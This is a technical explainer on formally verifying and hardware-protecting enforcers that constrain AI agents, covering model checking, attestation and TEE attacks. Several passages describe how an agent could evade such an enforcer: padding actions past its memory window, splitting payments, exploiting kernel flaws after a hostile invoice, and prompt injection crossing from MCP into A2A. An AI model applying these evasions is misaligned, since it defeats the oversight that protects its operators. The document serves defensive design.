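A SAT solver takes a formula about true and false values and either finds values that satisfy it or establishes that none exist. For k = 2, there are none. A violation needs a confidential read followed by a message, which leaves no room for the approval that would set ok. For k = 3, the solver finds a solution, and its values spell out a run:

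| Action | c | ok | u | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve | False | True | False | |
| 2. Read confidential record | True | True | True | |
| 3. Send outside | True | True | True | The enforcer allows the message, but R1 forbids it |

The developer can fix the fault by clearing ok at every confidential read, and then run the search again.

Four kinds of action give only 64 sequences of three, so a person could have found this fault by hand, but they give over a trillion sequences of twenty. A solver can often work out from a few choices that a large group of sequences is harmless, so it doesn't try them one at a time.

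R2 needs an SMT solver, which also handles numbers. Payment amounts and times become unknowns, so one search covers every possible amount. If an enforcer matched approvals to payments by invoice number alone, the solver could return a two-action run in which the agent pays more than the human approved.

### A violation just beyond the bound

Suppose a different enforcer for R1 applies the rule correctly but keeps only the last five events. The agent reads a payroll record, takes five harmless actions, and then sends an outside message. By then the enforcer no longer has a record of the read, so it allows the message.

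This run has seven actions, and no shorter run breaks R1. With only four harmless actions in between, the read would still be in memory and the enforcer would block the message. A search with a bound of six therefore finds no violation, even though any agent can defeat the enforcer by taking five harmless actions between the read and the message. If the memory held 1,000 events, the shortest violation would have 1,002 actions. Dogwood's default 24-hour window creates the same weakness, with a limit in hours instead of events.

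### Small instances and TLC

A limit on run length is different from two other limits that people also describe as "bounded".

| Method | What is limited | What a clean result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | The length of each run | Violations within k actions |
| Exhaustive search of a small instance | The number of agents, tools, servers and so on | Violations of any length in a system of that size |
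| Runtime monitoring | The check covers only the run that takes place | A violation in that run so far |

TLC checks specifications written in the language TLA+ by exhaustive search. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) describes a TLA+ specification as a condition on the starting state, called Init, and a relation called Next that defines the permitted steps. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every reachable state. TLC starts from the initial states and follows every permitted step until it finds no new states or reaches one that breaks an invariant. If a state breaks an invariant, TLC returns the steps that led to it. Because TLC recognises states it has already visited, it can cover runs of unlimited length in finite time.

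However, the instance may be too small to contain the fault. Under the earlier rule, payroll records must never be able to reach an outside server. An enforcer that blocks only direct links from the payroll server to an outside one will pass every check on a model with two servers, because an indirect route needs a third.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, used TLC to check five protocols that agents use to communicate with tools, editors and each other. Their system, AgentThread, extracts requirements from each protocol's documents with machine assistance, compiles them into TLA+ and checks each invariant separately. They limited the size of the instances and set a general bound of 12 operations.

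| Protocol | Size of the instance | Invariants that failed | Time for each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | 3 sessions, 3 tools, 8 messages | 7 of 9 | Under 3 minutes |
| Agent-to-Agent Protocol | 4 agents, 3 capabilities, 8 messages | 4 of 6 | Under 5 minutes |
| Agent Network Protocol | 3 agents, 6 messages | 4 of 7 | Under 2 minutes |
| Agent Communication Protocol | 3 agents, 3 capabilities, 6 messages | 4 of 6 | Under 1 minute |
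| Agent Client Protocol | 10 operations | 5 of 7 | Under 2 minutes |

These times are short partly because TLC stops at the first counterexample. An invariant that holds takes longer to check because TLC has to search the whole instance.

In one counterexample, which involves no attacker, an MCP session opens and closes but its credential remains valid. The specification doesn't require servers to revoke the credential, so Zheng and colleagues class this as a gap in the recommendations, not a breach. They also judge many of the other failures against what they think a protocol should require. A clearer breach is of MCP's requirement that servers sanitise tool outputs, since the reference software passed on five texts containing planted instructions unchanged.

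Zheng and colleagues report 35 gaps in the specifications and say that tests on real software confirmed 12 of them. TLC cannot have found all 35, since the paper lists ten gaps for MCP but only seven failed invariants. The rest presumably came from reading the documents. The researchers also modelled pairs of connected protocols, where 30 of 43 security requirements failed. For example, an instruction hidden in an MCP tool result can cross into the Agent-to-Agent Protocol and widen the authority that one agent passes to another, a flaw that checking either protocol alone would miss.

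### The small-scope hypothesis

The usual justification for checking small instances is the small-scope hypothesis that most faults show up in some small instance. Daniel Jackson built Alloy, another modelling language, around this idea. Zheng and colleagues defend their small instances similarly, pointing out that the real attacks they looked at needed only one tool per server or a single exposed endpoint, and that larger instances mostly add rearrangements of the same events.

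This defence works for the invariants that failed, because one violation in a small instance is enough to disprove an invariant. It is much weaker for the invariants that passed. Attacks that need few components are presumably easier to discover, so known attacks are a biased sample. The hypothesis also covers only most faults, and an attacker could succeed with a single fault that it doesn't cover.

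A developer can probably choose a bound more reliably by checking the enforcer's code for constants, such as the five-event memory limit that made the shortest violation long in the earlier example. The developer can then either search beyond these constants or make them smaller in the model. Reducing a memory of 1,000 events to five, for instance, keeps the fault and makes it reachable in seven actions.

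### When a bounded search proves the rule

A search that finds nothing is a proof for runs of every length if k reaches the completeness threshold, a length by which any fault in the model must have appeared. For the corrected enforcer with the bits c, ok and u, the agent can reach only four combinations of values, each within two actions. A violation would take one more action, so a search to k = 3 is enough. For the enforcer with five events of memory, the threshold is seven.

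Realistic systems can have much larger thresholds. A system with n bits of state has up to 2ⁿ states, and working out the exact threshold may be as hard as checking the property.

k-induction avoids the need for a threshold. The solver first checks that no run breaks the rule within k actions. It then considers any k good states in a row, starting anywhere, and looks for an action that leads from the last one to a violation. If there is none, the rule always holds, since a first violation later than k actions would need k good states just before it.

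For the corrected enforcer, the proof fails with k = 1. The solver returns a state in which u is true but c is false, meaning that the agent has read a record but the enforcer hasn't registered the read. A message from that state would break R1, but the agent can never reach it. With k = 2, the proof succeeds if the developer also requires the states to differ, because no action leads into such a state from a different one. The extra requirement is safe because a shortest violating run never visits the same state twice.

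Alternatively, the developer can prove the stronger claim that whenever u is true, c is true and ok is false. Every action preserves this claim, so ordinary induction suffices, as it did for Tether. Finding the right claim is usually the hard part. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents several tools to help. TLC tests a proposed claim on a small instance, Apalache uses an SMT solver to search bounded runs and check whether steps preserve the claim, and the TLA+ proof system checks the final proof. In one example, an agent tries to prove that two nodes never use a shared resource at the same time, and uses TLC's counterexamples to correct its claim.

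A company can also enforce the bound by ending every session after K actions. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* states a theorem of this form: if the solver finds no violation at bound K, no session of up to K actions contains one. According to the paper, Z3, a widely used SMT solver, handles problems of this size in seconds. But the model must include anything that persists between sessions. If the accounts agent saves payroll figures to a file on Monday, an enforcer that starts Tuesday's session with u set to false will let the agent send them out.

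All these proofs concern the model, and the enforcer's code may differ from it. Checkers such as CBMC for C, Kani for Rust and JBMC for Java work directly on code. They remove the risk of mistranslating the enforcer into a model, but the property they check may still be the wrong one.

### Cedar and other rules without history

Cedar policies keep no history, so checking them involves no transitions and no bound on run length. To compare an old policy with a new one, a solver can look for a request r that satisfies:

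`new policy permits r ∧ not (old policy permits r)`

In AWS's bulk-discount example, the order for 73 units of a limited edition satisfies the formula, so the solver can return it as a counterexample. If no request satisfied the formula, that would prove the edit permits nothing new. Swapping the two policies finds requests that the edit newly refuses. A solver can also check whether a rule can ever apply by searching for a request that meets all its conditions.

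These answers cover every request, which few checks on agents can match. Once Dogwood adds history to Cedar, however, run length matters again.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) also proves properties of single decisions. A language model writes a policy as a Python function, along with conditions on its inputs and outputs. The program verifier Nagini then tries to prove that the output meets its conditions whenever the inputs meet theirs. For R1, the proof might show that the function refuses a message whenever its inputs mark the address as external and u as true.

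In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks from 51.9 per cent to zero. A language-model judge also reduced it to zero, but the agent completed only 40.2 per cent of its tasks under the judge, compared with 63.3 per cent under VeriGuard. The results provide little evidence about the value of the proof, because when Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The proof might still prevent faults that these attacks didn't trigger. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof depends on a person confirming that the conditions express what the user wanted.

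### Comparing two versions of a written policy

Bounded model checking can help with that confirmation by comparing two formal versions of the same document. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, do this to build tests of whether agents follow written procedures. One of their examples is a manual for buying office hardware. A language model writes checks for a particular task, such as "make no purchase order if the monitor is in stock". Separately, it writes a model of which sequences of tool calls the manual permits. An SMT solver then searches runs up to a fixed length for disagreements:

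- A run that passes every check but breaks the model suggests that the checks are too weak or the model is too strict.
- A run that obeys the model but fails exactly one check suggests the opposite.

Software uses these runs to repair the checks and the model, and a person helps only if that fails. The researchers produced 285 tasks in six fields this way, some from manuals of more than 50 pages. The same comparison could expose errors in an enforcer's rules, but it can't expose a misreading that both versions share or a disagreement that appears only in longer runs.

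Some human work remains even when software generates most of the formal material. *Soteria* (2026), which verifies an agent's plans before execution and enforces them at runtime, reports a few hours of preparation for each of three test sets, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the generated output.

### Probabilistic model checking

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a violation is, whereas the methods so far check only whether one is possible. It requires a model of how the agent usually behaves. The standard choice is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to every other state.

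Suppose the accounts agent has no enforcer and has just read a payroll record. At each step it sends an outside message with probability 0.1, obtains approval with probability 0.3, and does something else with probability 0.6. Let x be the probability, over runs of any length, that it sends a message before obtaining approval. Then x = 0.1 + 0.6x, so x = 0.25. Within three steps, the probability is 0.1 + 0.06 + 0.036 = 0.196.

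An attacker can change these numbers. If a planted instruction raises the probability of sending to 0.9 and lowers the other two to 0.05 each, x rises to about 0.95. A correct enforcer for R1 keeps the probability of a violation at zero in both cases, because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the agent tends to do. Probabilities are more useful when no absolute guarantee is available, for example when the agent can't control its surroundings.

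*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a probabilistic form of bounded checking, in which a run of up to k steps must obey the rule with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper describes this as "confidence" that the rule holds across all such runs, but the definition permits a fraction δ of them to break it. With δ = 0.01, a company that ran its agent 1,000 times a day could expect up to ten runs a day to break the rule. The paper's pilot study tests a way of generating test scenarios and doesn't try this method.

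One of their example rules requires the agent to eventually file a report for any transaction above $10,000. No finite run can break this rule, so the search formula for R1 would never find a violation. A checker would have to look for a run that repeats forever without a report, or the company would have to set a deadline for the report.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses deadlines in this way. For a rule that a car must move within 100 time units of a green light, its model includes a countdown that ends in a violation state. ProbGuard records an agent's runs and reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on. It then estimates a Markov chain from how often one situation follows another. While the agent works, ProbGuard uses the PRISM model checker to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe. If the probability falls below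 a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to the prompt.

The table shows results for an agent doing simulated household tasks.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warning looks like the best compromise, but the agent can ignore it, so in that mode ProbGuard monitors the agent without enforcing the policy. Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but it also prevented most of the work. Wang and colleagues cut the time for each check from about 430 milliseconds to under 50 by calculating the probabilities in advance.

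They also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator whose software doesn't use a language model. Its earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, but the threshold that produced it also raised false alarms on every safe drive. At a threshold with no false alarms, warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead.

The estimated probabilities are uncertain. Wang and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed to be 95 per cent confident that an estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability. For the household tasks, that number ranges from 530 to about 100,000, but they used 30 runs per task. They say they were testing whether the warnings are useful, not certifying the model. Even with enough runs, the estimates would not cover an agent whose behaviour depends on history that the chosen facts leave out, or one that an attacker has caused to behave differently.

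Shields for reinforcement learning have a similar problem when they check only a limited number of steps ahead. Könighofer and colleagues describe such shields for 31 Atari games, with 43 safety rules in total. The shields block an action if its probability of staying safe within that horizon is too low. The resulting agents were the safest available for those games at the time, but such a shield can still let an agent reach a position where every option leads to a violation just beyond the horizon.

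## Trusted hardware and attestation

A proof that the enforcer applies R1 and R2 correctly is of little use if someone can change the enforcer afterwards, as anyone who controls its host machine can. An administrator could delete R2 from the policy file, reset R1's bit u in memory, or copy the payment credential and make payments without the enforcer. On a rented machine, the cloud provider could do the same through the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer among several virtual machines.

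A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the enforcer's memory from all this software, and attestation shows outsiders which program is inside.

### How the processor protects memory

AMD's SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain its design. They work at Confidential AI, a company that sells services based on this technology. A small secure processor on the chip generates a random key for each virtual machine and never reveals it to the hypervisor. Data stays readable inside the chip, but the memory controller encrypts whatever it writes to the memory modules:

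`ciphertext = E(key, address, data)`

Because the result depends on the address, a block of ciphertext copied to another address decrypts to garbage.

Encryption alone would leave the enforcer open to replay. Before the agent reads a payroll record, the hypervisor could copy the encrypted page that holds u. After u becomes true, the hypervisor could put the old copy back at the same address, where it would decrypt correctly and make u false again.

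SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records, for every 4-kilobyte page, which virtual machine owns it, the address where it should appear, and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. The processor checks the table before the hypervisor writes to a page, so the hypervisor can't overwrite u. The hypervisor could instead redirect the address to a different page, but only the virtual machine can mark that page as accepted. The virtual machine's next access to the address would therefore raise an exception, and the virtual machine should then shut down. An attacker limited to software should thus never be able to make the enforcer read an old value as current.

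The hypervisor can still switch the virtual machine off. SEV-SNP makes no promise of availability.

### What lies inside the boundary

TEEs differ mainly in how much they enclose. Forough and colleagues compare the main types.

| Technology | Inside the boundary | Software to trust besides the chip maker's |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Selected parts of one program (an enclave) | The enclave's code |
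| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Its start-up firmware, operating system and programs |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine (a trust domain) | The same as for SEV-SNP |
| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine (a realm) | The same as for SEV-SNP |
| NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | The memory and computations of a graphics processor (GPU) | The GPU's programs and the confidential virtual machine that controls it |

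SGX has the smallest trusted computing base and comes closest to meeting Anderson's size requirement. A monitor for R1 would fit easily in an enclave, and the operating system would not need to be trusted. A confidential virtual machine does include the operating system in its trusted computing base, so a kernel flaw could let an attacker take over the enforcer even if the enforcer's own code has been proved correct. However, a virtual machine can run existing software largely unchanged.

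Every type also relies on the chip maker. SEV-SNP depends on the secure processor's firmware and the main processor's microcode, the low-level code that controls how that processor carries out instructions. TDX depends on an Intel firmware module and on an SGX enclave that signs its reports, so a flaw in SGX can undermine TDX.

The enforcer needs a confidential GPU only if a language model runs inside the same boundary. R1 and R2 don't require one, because they hold regardless of what the model outputs.

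### Attestation step by step

Suppose the company runs its enforcer in an SEV-SNP virtual machine on a rented server. The bank accepts payment orders only from a sender that holds a secret credential, and it wants to give that credential only to an enforcer that applies R2.

RFC 9334, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, names the roles in an attestation exchange. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. Here, the attester is the enforcer's virtual machine, the verifier is a service the bank runs, and the relying party is the bank's payments system. The verifier also needs AMD to vouch for its chips, and someone to supply the expected measurement of the correct enforcer. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) uses the RFC's roles to analyse cloud services.

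The secure processor computes this measurement as it loads the virtual machine, page by page:

`new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page), address, type, permissions)`

SHA-384 is a hash function, which turns any input into a short, practically unique fingerprint. Since each digest is computed partly from the previous one, changing a single byte or loading the pages in a different order changes the final measurement. The bank can obtain the expected measurement by building the enforcer from its source code, but only if the build is exactly reproducible, because even a different timestamp in a file would change the result.

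The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends the enforcer a random number, the challenge.
2. The enforcer creates a pair of keys, one public and one private, and hashes the challenge together with the public key.
3. The enforcer sends this hash to the secure processor and requests a report.
4. The secure processor writes a report containing the hash, the measurement, the firmware versions and the machine's security settings. It signs the report with a key unique to that chip and firmware version.
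5. The verifier checks the chain of certificates. AMD's root key vouches for an intermediate key, which vouches for the chip's key. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, because an attacker on the network could supply a false one. It also checks that AMD hasn't revoked the chip's certificate.
6. The verifier checks the signature and compares the contents with what it expects. The measurement must match, debugging must be off, the firmware must be recent enough, and the hash must match the challenge and the enforcer's public key.
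7. If everything matches, the verifier notifies the payments system, which encrypts the credential with the enforcer's public key. Only the enforcer has the private key that can decrypt it.

If any check fails, the bank keeps the credential.

### Including the policy in the measurement

The measurement covers only what the secure processor loads at launch. In a typical setup, this is the start-up firmware, the kernel, an initial file system, the kernel's settings and the processor's starting state. Eisoldt and colleagues note that some setups measure only the firmware.

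An enforcer that reads its rules from a disk after launch would therefore have the same measurement with or without R2, so the company could delete R2 and still pass every check. To prevent this, the developer can put the policy in the initial file system, or the enforcer can hash the policy when loading it and include that hash in step 2. The bank can trust this hash because the measurement covers the code that computes it.

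Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a similar problem in the company's own product, where one virtual machine hosts many containers. These are separately packaged programs that start after the machine launches. Two containers on the same machine have the same launch measurement even if they run different code. If the key service checked only that measurement, either container could obtain the other's secrets.

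Intel TDX has four registers for recording what happens after launch. Software in the virtual machine can add hashes to them as it loads the kernel, its settings and later programs. A verifier can check these hashes too, provided the software that records them is trustworthy.

The choice of verifier also matters, because a bank that lets its cloud provider verify the evidence is trusting the party that the hardware was meant to exclude. Eisoldt and colleagues found that all the major cloud providers keep control of critical parts of the trusted software, and that some intervene in attestation itself. The problem has practical consequences in Germany, where the health agency gematik requires TEEs for electronic patient records so that operators are technically unable to access protected data.

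### Withholding the credential

A failed attestation doesn't by itself stop an agent from acting. If the accounts agent already held a payment credential, it could keep making payments after the company replaced the enforcer, and the bank would learn only that something had changed.

If the credential is released only after successful attestation, an enforcer without R2 can't get it, because its measurement is different, and the bank rejects its payments. The bank doesn't have to detect tampering or persuade the company to act on a warning. If the enforcer crashes or the hypervisor switches it off, payments stop too.

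Keeping the credential inside the enforcer also helps with complete mediation. The script month_end.py can't pay anyone from the company's account, whatever network connections it opens, because it doesn't have the credential. This requires the enforcer to sign payment orders itself and never give the credential to the agent. The bank must also refuse payments from that account made any other way. For R1, the company could keep its mail server password in the enforcer, but it would still need network rules to stop a script from sending data directly to an outside server.

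A credential should expire quickly. If it lasts an hour, the enforcer must pass attestation every hour to keep making payments. When somebody finds a flaw in a version of the enforcer, the bank can remove that version's measurement from its list, and that version will lose access within the hour.

SEV-SNP can also block the launch of an unapproved program. The owner signs the expected measurement in advance, and the secure processor halts the launch if the actual measurement differs. After a successful launch, each attestation report includes a hash of the owner's key. If the bank signs the measurements, its verifier can check for that hash instead of keeping a list of every approved version.

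### What a valid report leaves open

Assuming nobody has broken the hardware, a valid report shows that particular code started on a genuine AMD chip with particular firmware, but not that the code is correct. The faulty R1 enforcer that failed to clear its approval bit would have a stable measurement, and the bank could approve it by mistake. Formal verification addresses this gap. A proof about the source code, together with a reproducible build, connects the measurement to the proved program, as long as the compiler works correctly.

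An attestation report also does not show that the enforcer's inputs are true, whether they come from the company's directory, the approval system or the clock. A host that controls the enforcer's clock can slow it down until an hour-old approval seems five minutes old and satisfies R2. Recent AMD processors offer a clock that the hypervisor can't alter, but Asad and colleagues note that the attestation report does not directly show whether a virtual machine uses it. The bank therefore has to check that the measured software requires this clock.

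Attestation also says nothing about the agent's behaviour beyond the rules, so the agent could still get around R2 by splitting a payment.

### Old reports and old state

The random challenge prevents anyone from reusing an old report. But even a new report describes the virtual machine as it was at launch. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the enforcer an hour later, the next report will contain the same measurement, and the bank will renew the credential.

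The host can also exploit old state, because memory protection doesn't extend to the disk. Suppose the enforcer saves u to an encrypted file so that the record of a payroll read survives a restart. The host can restore a copy of the file from before the read and restart the virtual machine. The file decrypts correctly, the measurement matches, and u is false, so the agent can send the payroll data out. The attack requires only restoring an old file and restarting the machine, which every cloud provider can do.

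Storing the file in a virtual TPM, a software version of a security chip, may not help. Eisoldt and colleagues explain that a virtual TPM typically keeps its contents in a file on the host. This host file is often encrypted but has no built-in protection against tampering or rollback.

A common defence is a counter outside the host's control. The enforcer could increase a counter at the bank each time it saved its state, and refuse any saved state with an older number. For R1 and R2, it is simpler to discard the saved state. After every restart, the enforcer sets u to true and assumes that it has no approvals. The agent then has to ask for some approvals again, but an attacker gains nothing by rolling back the disk. Discarding the state wouldn't work for a rule that limits total payments per month, because forgetting earlier payments would make the rule more permissive.

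### Attacks by the host's software

Some attacks let the hypervisor bypass the processor's protection without physical access to the hardware. They matter most for TEEs because TEEs are designed to withstand a hostile hypervisor.

Side channels reveal secrets through indirect signs such as timing or the contents of shared caches. In one type, a malicious hypervisor watches a virtual machine's encrypted memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so the hypervisor can tell when a value changes back to an earlier one. AMD responded with ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. A verifier can require this feature because the attestation report shows whether it is active. But AMD excludes side channels in general from SEV-SNP's guarantees.

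*SKYFALL* describes a newer side channel, in which privileged host software recovers data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. AMD assigned it the identifier CVE-2026-40671. The attack breaks confidentiality, which can completely defeat an enforcer that depends on a secret. For example, anyone who steals the payment credential can make payments without going through the enforcer.

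*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, showed that host software can break the integrity of a protected virtual machine by changing its stack pointer, which a running program uses to find its current working data and the place to continue after finishing a function. According to CISPA, the German research centre where the researchers work, the attack can manipulate programs and bypass authentication without reading any protected data. They demonstrated it against OpenSSH and sudo, two programs that control access to computers. An attacker might use the same technique to make an enforcer skip its check of R2, and the launch measurement would not change.

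The attacker needs administrator-level control of the host. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the severity as low (3.2 out of 10) on one version of the standard scale and medium (4.6) on a newer one. These ratings understate the danger to a bank relying on attestation, because the scale lowers the score of an attack that requires administrator privileges, even though SEV-SNP is designed to protect against administrators.

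AMD released corrected microcode in July 2025, six months before it published the vulnerability in January 2026. The full firmware package for the EPYC 9004 family of server processors followed only in December 2025. In February 2026, AMD added the minimum microcode versions that a verifier should require. For standard EPYC 7003 "Milan" chips, for example, the microcode field in the report must be at least DE in hexadecimal. The bank can check this field to see whether the fix is installed, without trusting the cloud provider's word.

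Debian's *CVE-2025-29943* lists the microcode packages in the bookworm and trixie releases of its operating system as vulnerable, and those in the newer forky and sid branches as fixed. A server running trixie might still have received the fix through a firmware update from its manufacturer, so the version in the attestation report is a better guide to whether it is patched than the operating system.

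*Mior* (2026) goes further and breaks attestation. While the machine starts up, the attack redirects some of the secure processor's memory accesses to a device that the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but critical protections remain off. The host can then read and change a virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. Khandelwal writes in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that both attacks require control of the hypervisor, and that Mior also requires control of the BIOS, the software that starts the machine. A cloud provider normally controls both.

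A verifier can usually exclude machines with known flaws by requiring a minimum firmware version. A chip's signing key depends on its firmware version, so a machine with old firmware should be unable to sign as if it had the new one. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) defeated this defence on Milan, the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP. Using only software, they extracted the secret from which a chip derives all its signing keys, which lets an attacker forge reports that claim any firmware version. Asad and colleagues write that AMD has patched the flaw the researchers used. The patch doesn't protect a chip whose secret has already been extracted, because the chip can't replace that secret.

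### Attacks on the memory bus

Other attacks require brief physical access to the server. The attacker inserts an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Memory type | What the interposer does | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Reads encrypted data | Secrets from SGX, including signing keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Makes two addresses refer to the same memory | Reading and changing memory protected by SGX |
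| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Reads encrypted data | Secrets from TDX and SEV-SNP, including private signing keys |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Discards writes, leaving old data in place | Control of TDX virtual machines, with more limited effects on SEV-SNP |

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail worked even with ciphertext hiding turned on. That feature limits what the hypervisor can read, but the interposer reads directly from the memory bus. TEE.fail threatens newer systems than the first two attacks did because it works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. SecurityWeek adds that it breaks attestation for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, because that attestation relies on a confidential virtual machine.

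DDRop exploits the fact that confidential virtual machines don't check whether each value read from memory is the latest one written. Their designers left out this check because the machines encrypt so much memory. When the interposer discards a write, the processor reads the old value and decrypts it without error. SEV-SNP's page table stops the hypervisor from putting old data back but can't detect that new data never arrived. In the enforcer, a discarded write could leave u false after a payroll read.

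The researchers also overwrote a virtual machine's launch measurement on TDX, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The company could use this attack to run an enforcer without R2 while presenting the approved enforcer's measurement. The interposer costs less than $200 to build, and the researchers said they were releasing its design and code.

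Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel declined to issue a vulnerability identifier for WireTap or Battering RAM, but noted that an optional mode that adds a cryptographic integrity check to memory gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel took the same position on the newer attack in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. The TEE.fail researchers recommended software countermeasures, though these are likely to be expensive. They had no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that a simple software patch isn't feasible.

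Whether this exclusion is acceptable depends on who has physical access. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that users must trust the company that keeps the hardware while distrusting the one that operates the hypervisor, even though a cloud provider usually does both. That is reasonable if the main worry is a hacker or a rogue administrator working remotely. It is much less reasonable if the company that the bank wants to check keeps the server in its own office, where it can open the case.

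Each processor signs reports with its own key, but as Keysight (2025) explains, a verifier can't tell whether a report came from the processor or from somebody who stole its key. An attacker who breaks into one server's processor could use its key to sign reports that make altered enforcers on ordinary machines anywhere appear genuine.

The bank can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from particular machines in a data centre with good physical security. Intel recommends that relying parties consider the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and says that owners can identify their machines through the certificates they hold. On AMD systems, the report can include the chip's identifier. But some cloud providers use an alternative signing key that hides which chip produced the report, and a bank that wants to check the machine would have to refuse reports signed with that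 key.

Checking the machine's identity may also help protect the connection that carries the credential. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard protocol for encrypted connections. An attacker can divert such a connection to a compromised machine without the client noticing, because the protocol verifies which software is running but not which machine it is running on. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp is one of the affected systems.

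## Running agents and their enforcers inside trusted hardware

The bank's attestation scheme puts only the enforcer in a confidential virtual machine. If the accounts agent runs on an ordinary rented machine, the operator can still read its prompts, including any payroll records in them. The company may therefore want to protect the agent too, and the simplest way is to run it in the same virtual machine as the enforcer.

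SEV-SNP protects a virtual machine from its host, but it does not protect the programs inside from each other. An agent that had just read a hostile invoice could exploit a kernel flaw from inside the virtual machine, and Asad and colleagues note that the design does not prevent this. The agent could then set R1's bit u to false or steal the payment credential. An enforcer that shares a TEE with an agent therefore needs another barrier inside the TEE to separate the two.

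### Privilege levels within a virtual machine

SEV-SNP offers such a barrier as an optional feature. *The Road to Trust* (2024) explains that a confidential virtual machine can divide its address space into four privilege levels, numbered from 0 (the most privileged) to 3. *PS-UIE* (2026) adds that all four levels use the same physical addresses, but the processor's page table for SEV-SNP can hold separate read, write and execute permissions for each level. Code at one level can change the permissions of less privileged levels.

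Suppose the enforcer runs at level 1 and the agent at level 2. Code at level 0 or 1 can remove all of level 2's permissions for the page that holds u. If the agent then tries to write to that page, the processor raises a fault, even if the agent controls everything else at level 2.

Researchers used these levels before anyone applied them to agents. *Cabin* (2024) confines untrusted programs to protect the virtual machine's operating system, and *The Road to Trust* builds enclaves inside a confidential virtual machine.

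### How Omega divides the machine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs many agents and their enforcer in one SEV-SNP virtual machine. Omega uses three of the virtual machine's four privilege levels.

| Level | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trusted monitor | Sets the other levels' permissions and records measurements of software that loads after launch |
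| 1 | Agent platform and orchestrator | Control the network, storage and GPU, start agents, check their actions against policies and keep the log |
| 2 | Agents and the language-model service | Do the agents' work |

Agents can't access the network or storage directly and must request both from level 1. If month_end.py ran inside an agent's area, it couldn't connect to the outside server. But if the script ran on a separate tool server, Omega, like a gateway, couldn't observe what it did there.

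The barrier between two agents is weaker than the one between an agent and the enforcer. There are only four levels, so all agents share level 2, and the platform separates them with ordinary page tables. The enforcer also has to read agents' messages, and a bug in handling them could let an agent into level 1. That level contains Linux and a Python orchestrator, which is far too much code to meet Anderson's size requirement.

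Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would avoid some of these problems. Bodea and colleagues reject this because each one takes about 18 seconds to boot and SEV-SNP allows only about 500 per server. Each machine also needs memory for its own operating system, and messages between machines require extra copying and encryption. These are good reasons for a cloud service that starts thousands of short-lived agents, but a company that keeps one accounts agent running for months could easily afford two machines, one for the agent and one for the enforcer.

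Omega also protects the language model. The platform verifies an NVIDIA H100 GPU's attestation report and sets up an encrypted channel to it, and the GPU rejects requests that arrive any other way. A separate service at level 2 runs the model, so agents can send it prompts but can't read its weights. This service batches requests from several agents to save time, so a flaw in it could expose one agent's prompts to another.

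### Attesting only the parts that change

A user of Omega wants to know which platform, model, agent and policy produced a particular result. Measuring all of these would take about 26 seconds per request. Omega's differential attestation avoids most of this work by reusing measurements of parts that haven't changed.

| What Omega attests | Time | When |
|---|---|---|
| The platform, including the GPU | 8.3 s | When a user first connects |
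| The model | 15.6 s | When Omega first loads it |
| The agent | 1.6 s | When Omega first loads it |
| The request and result | About 0.2 s | Every time |

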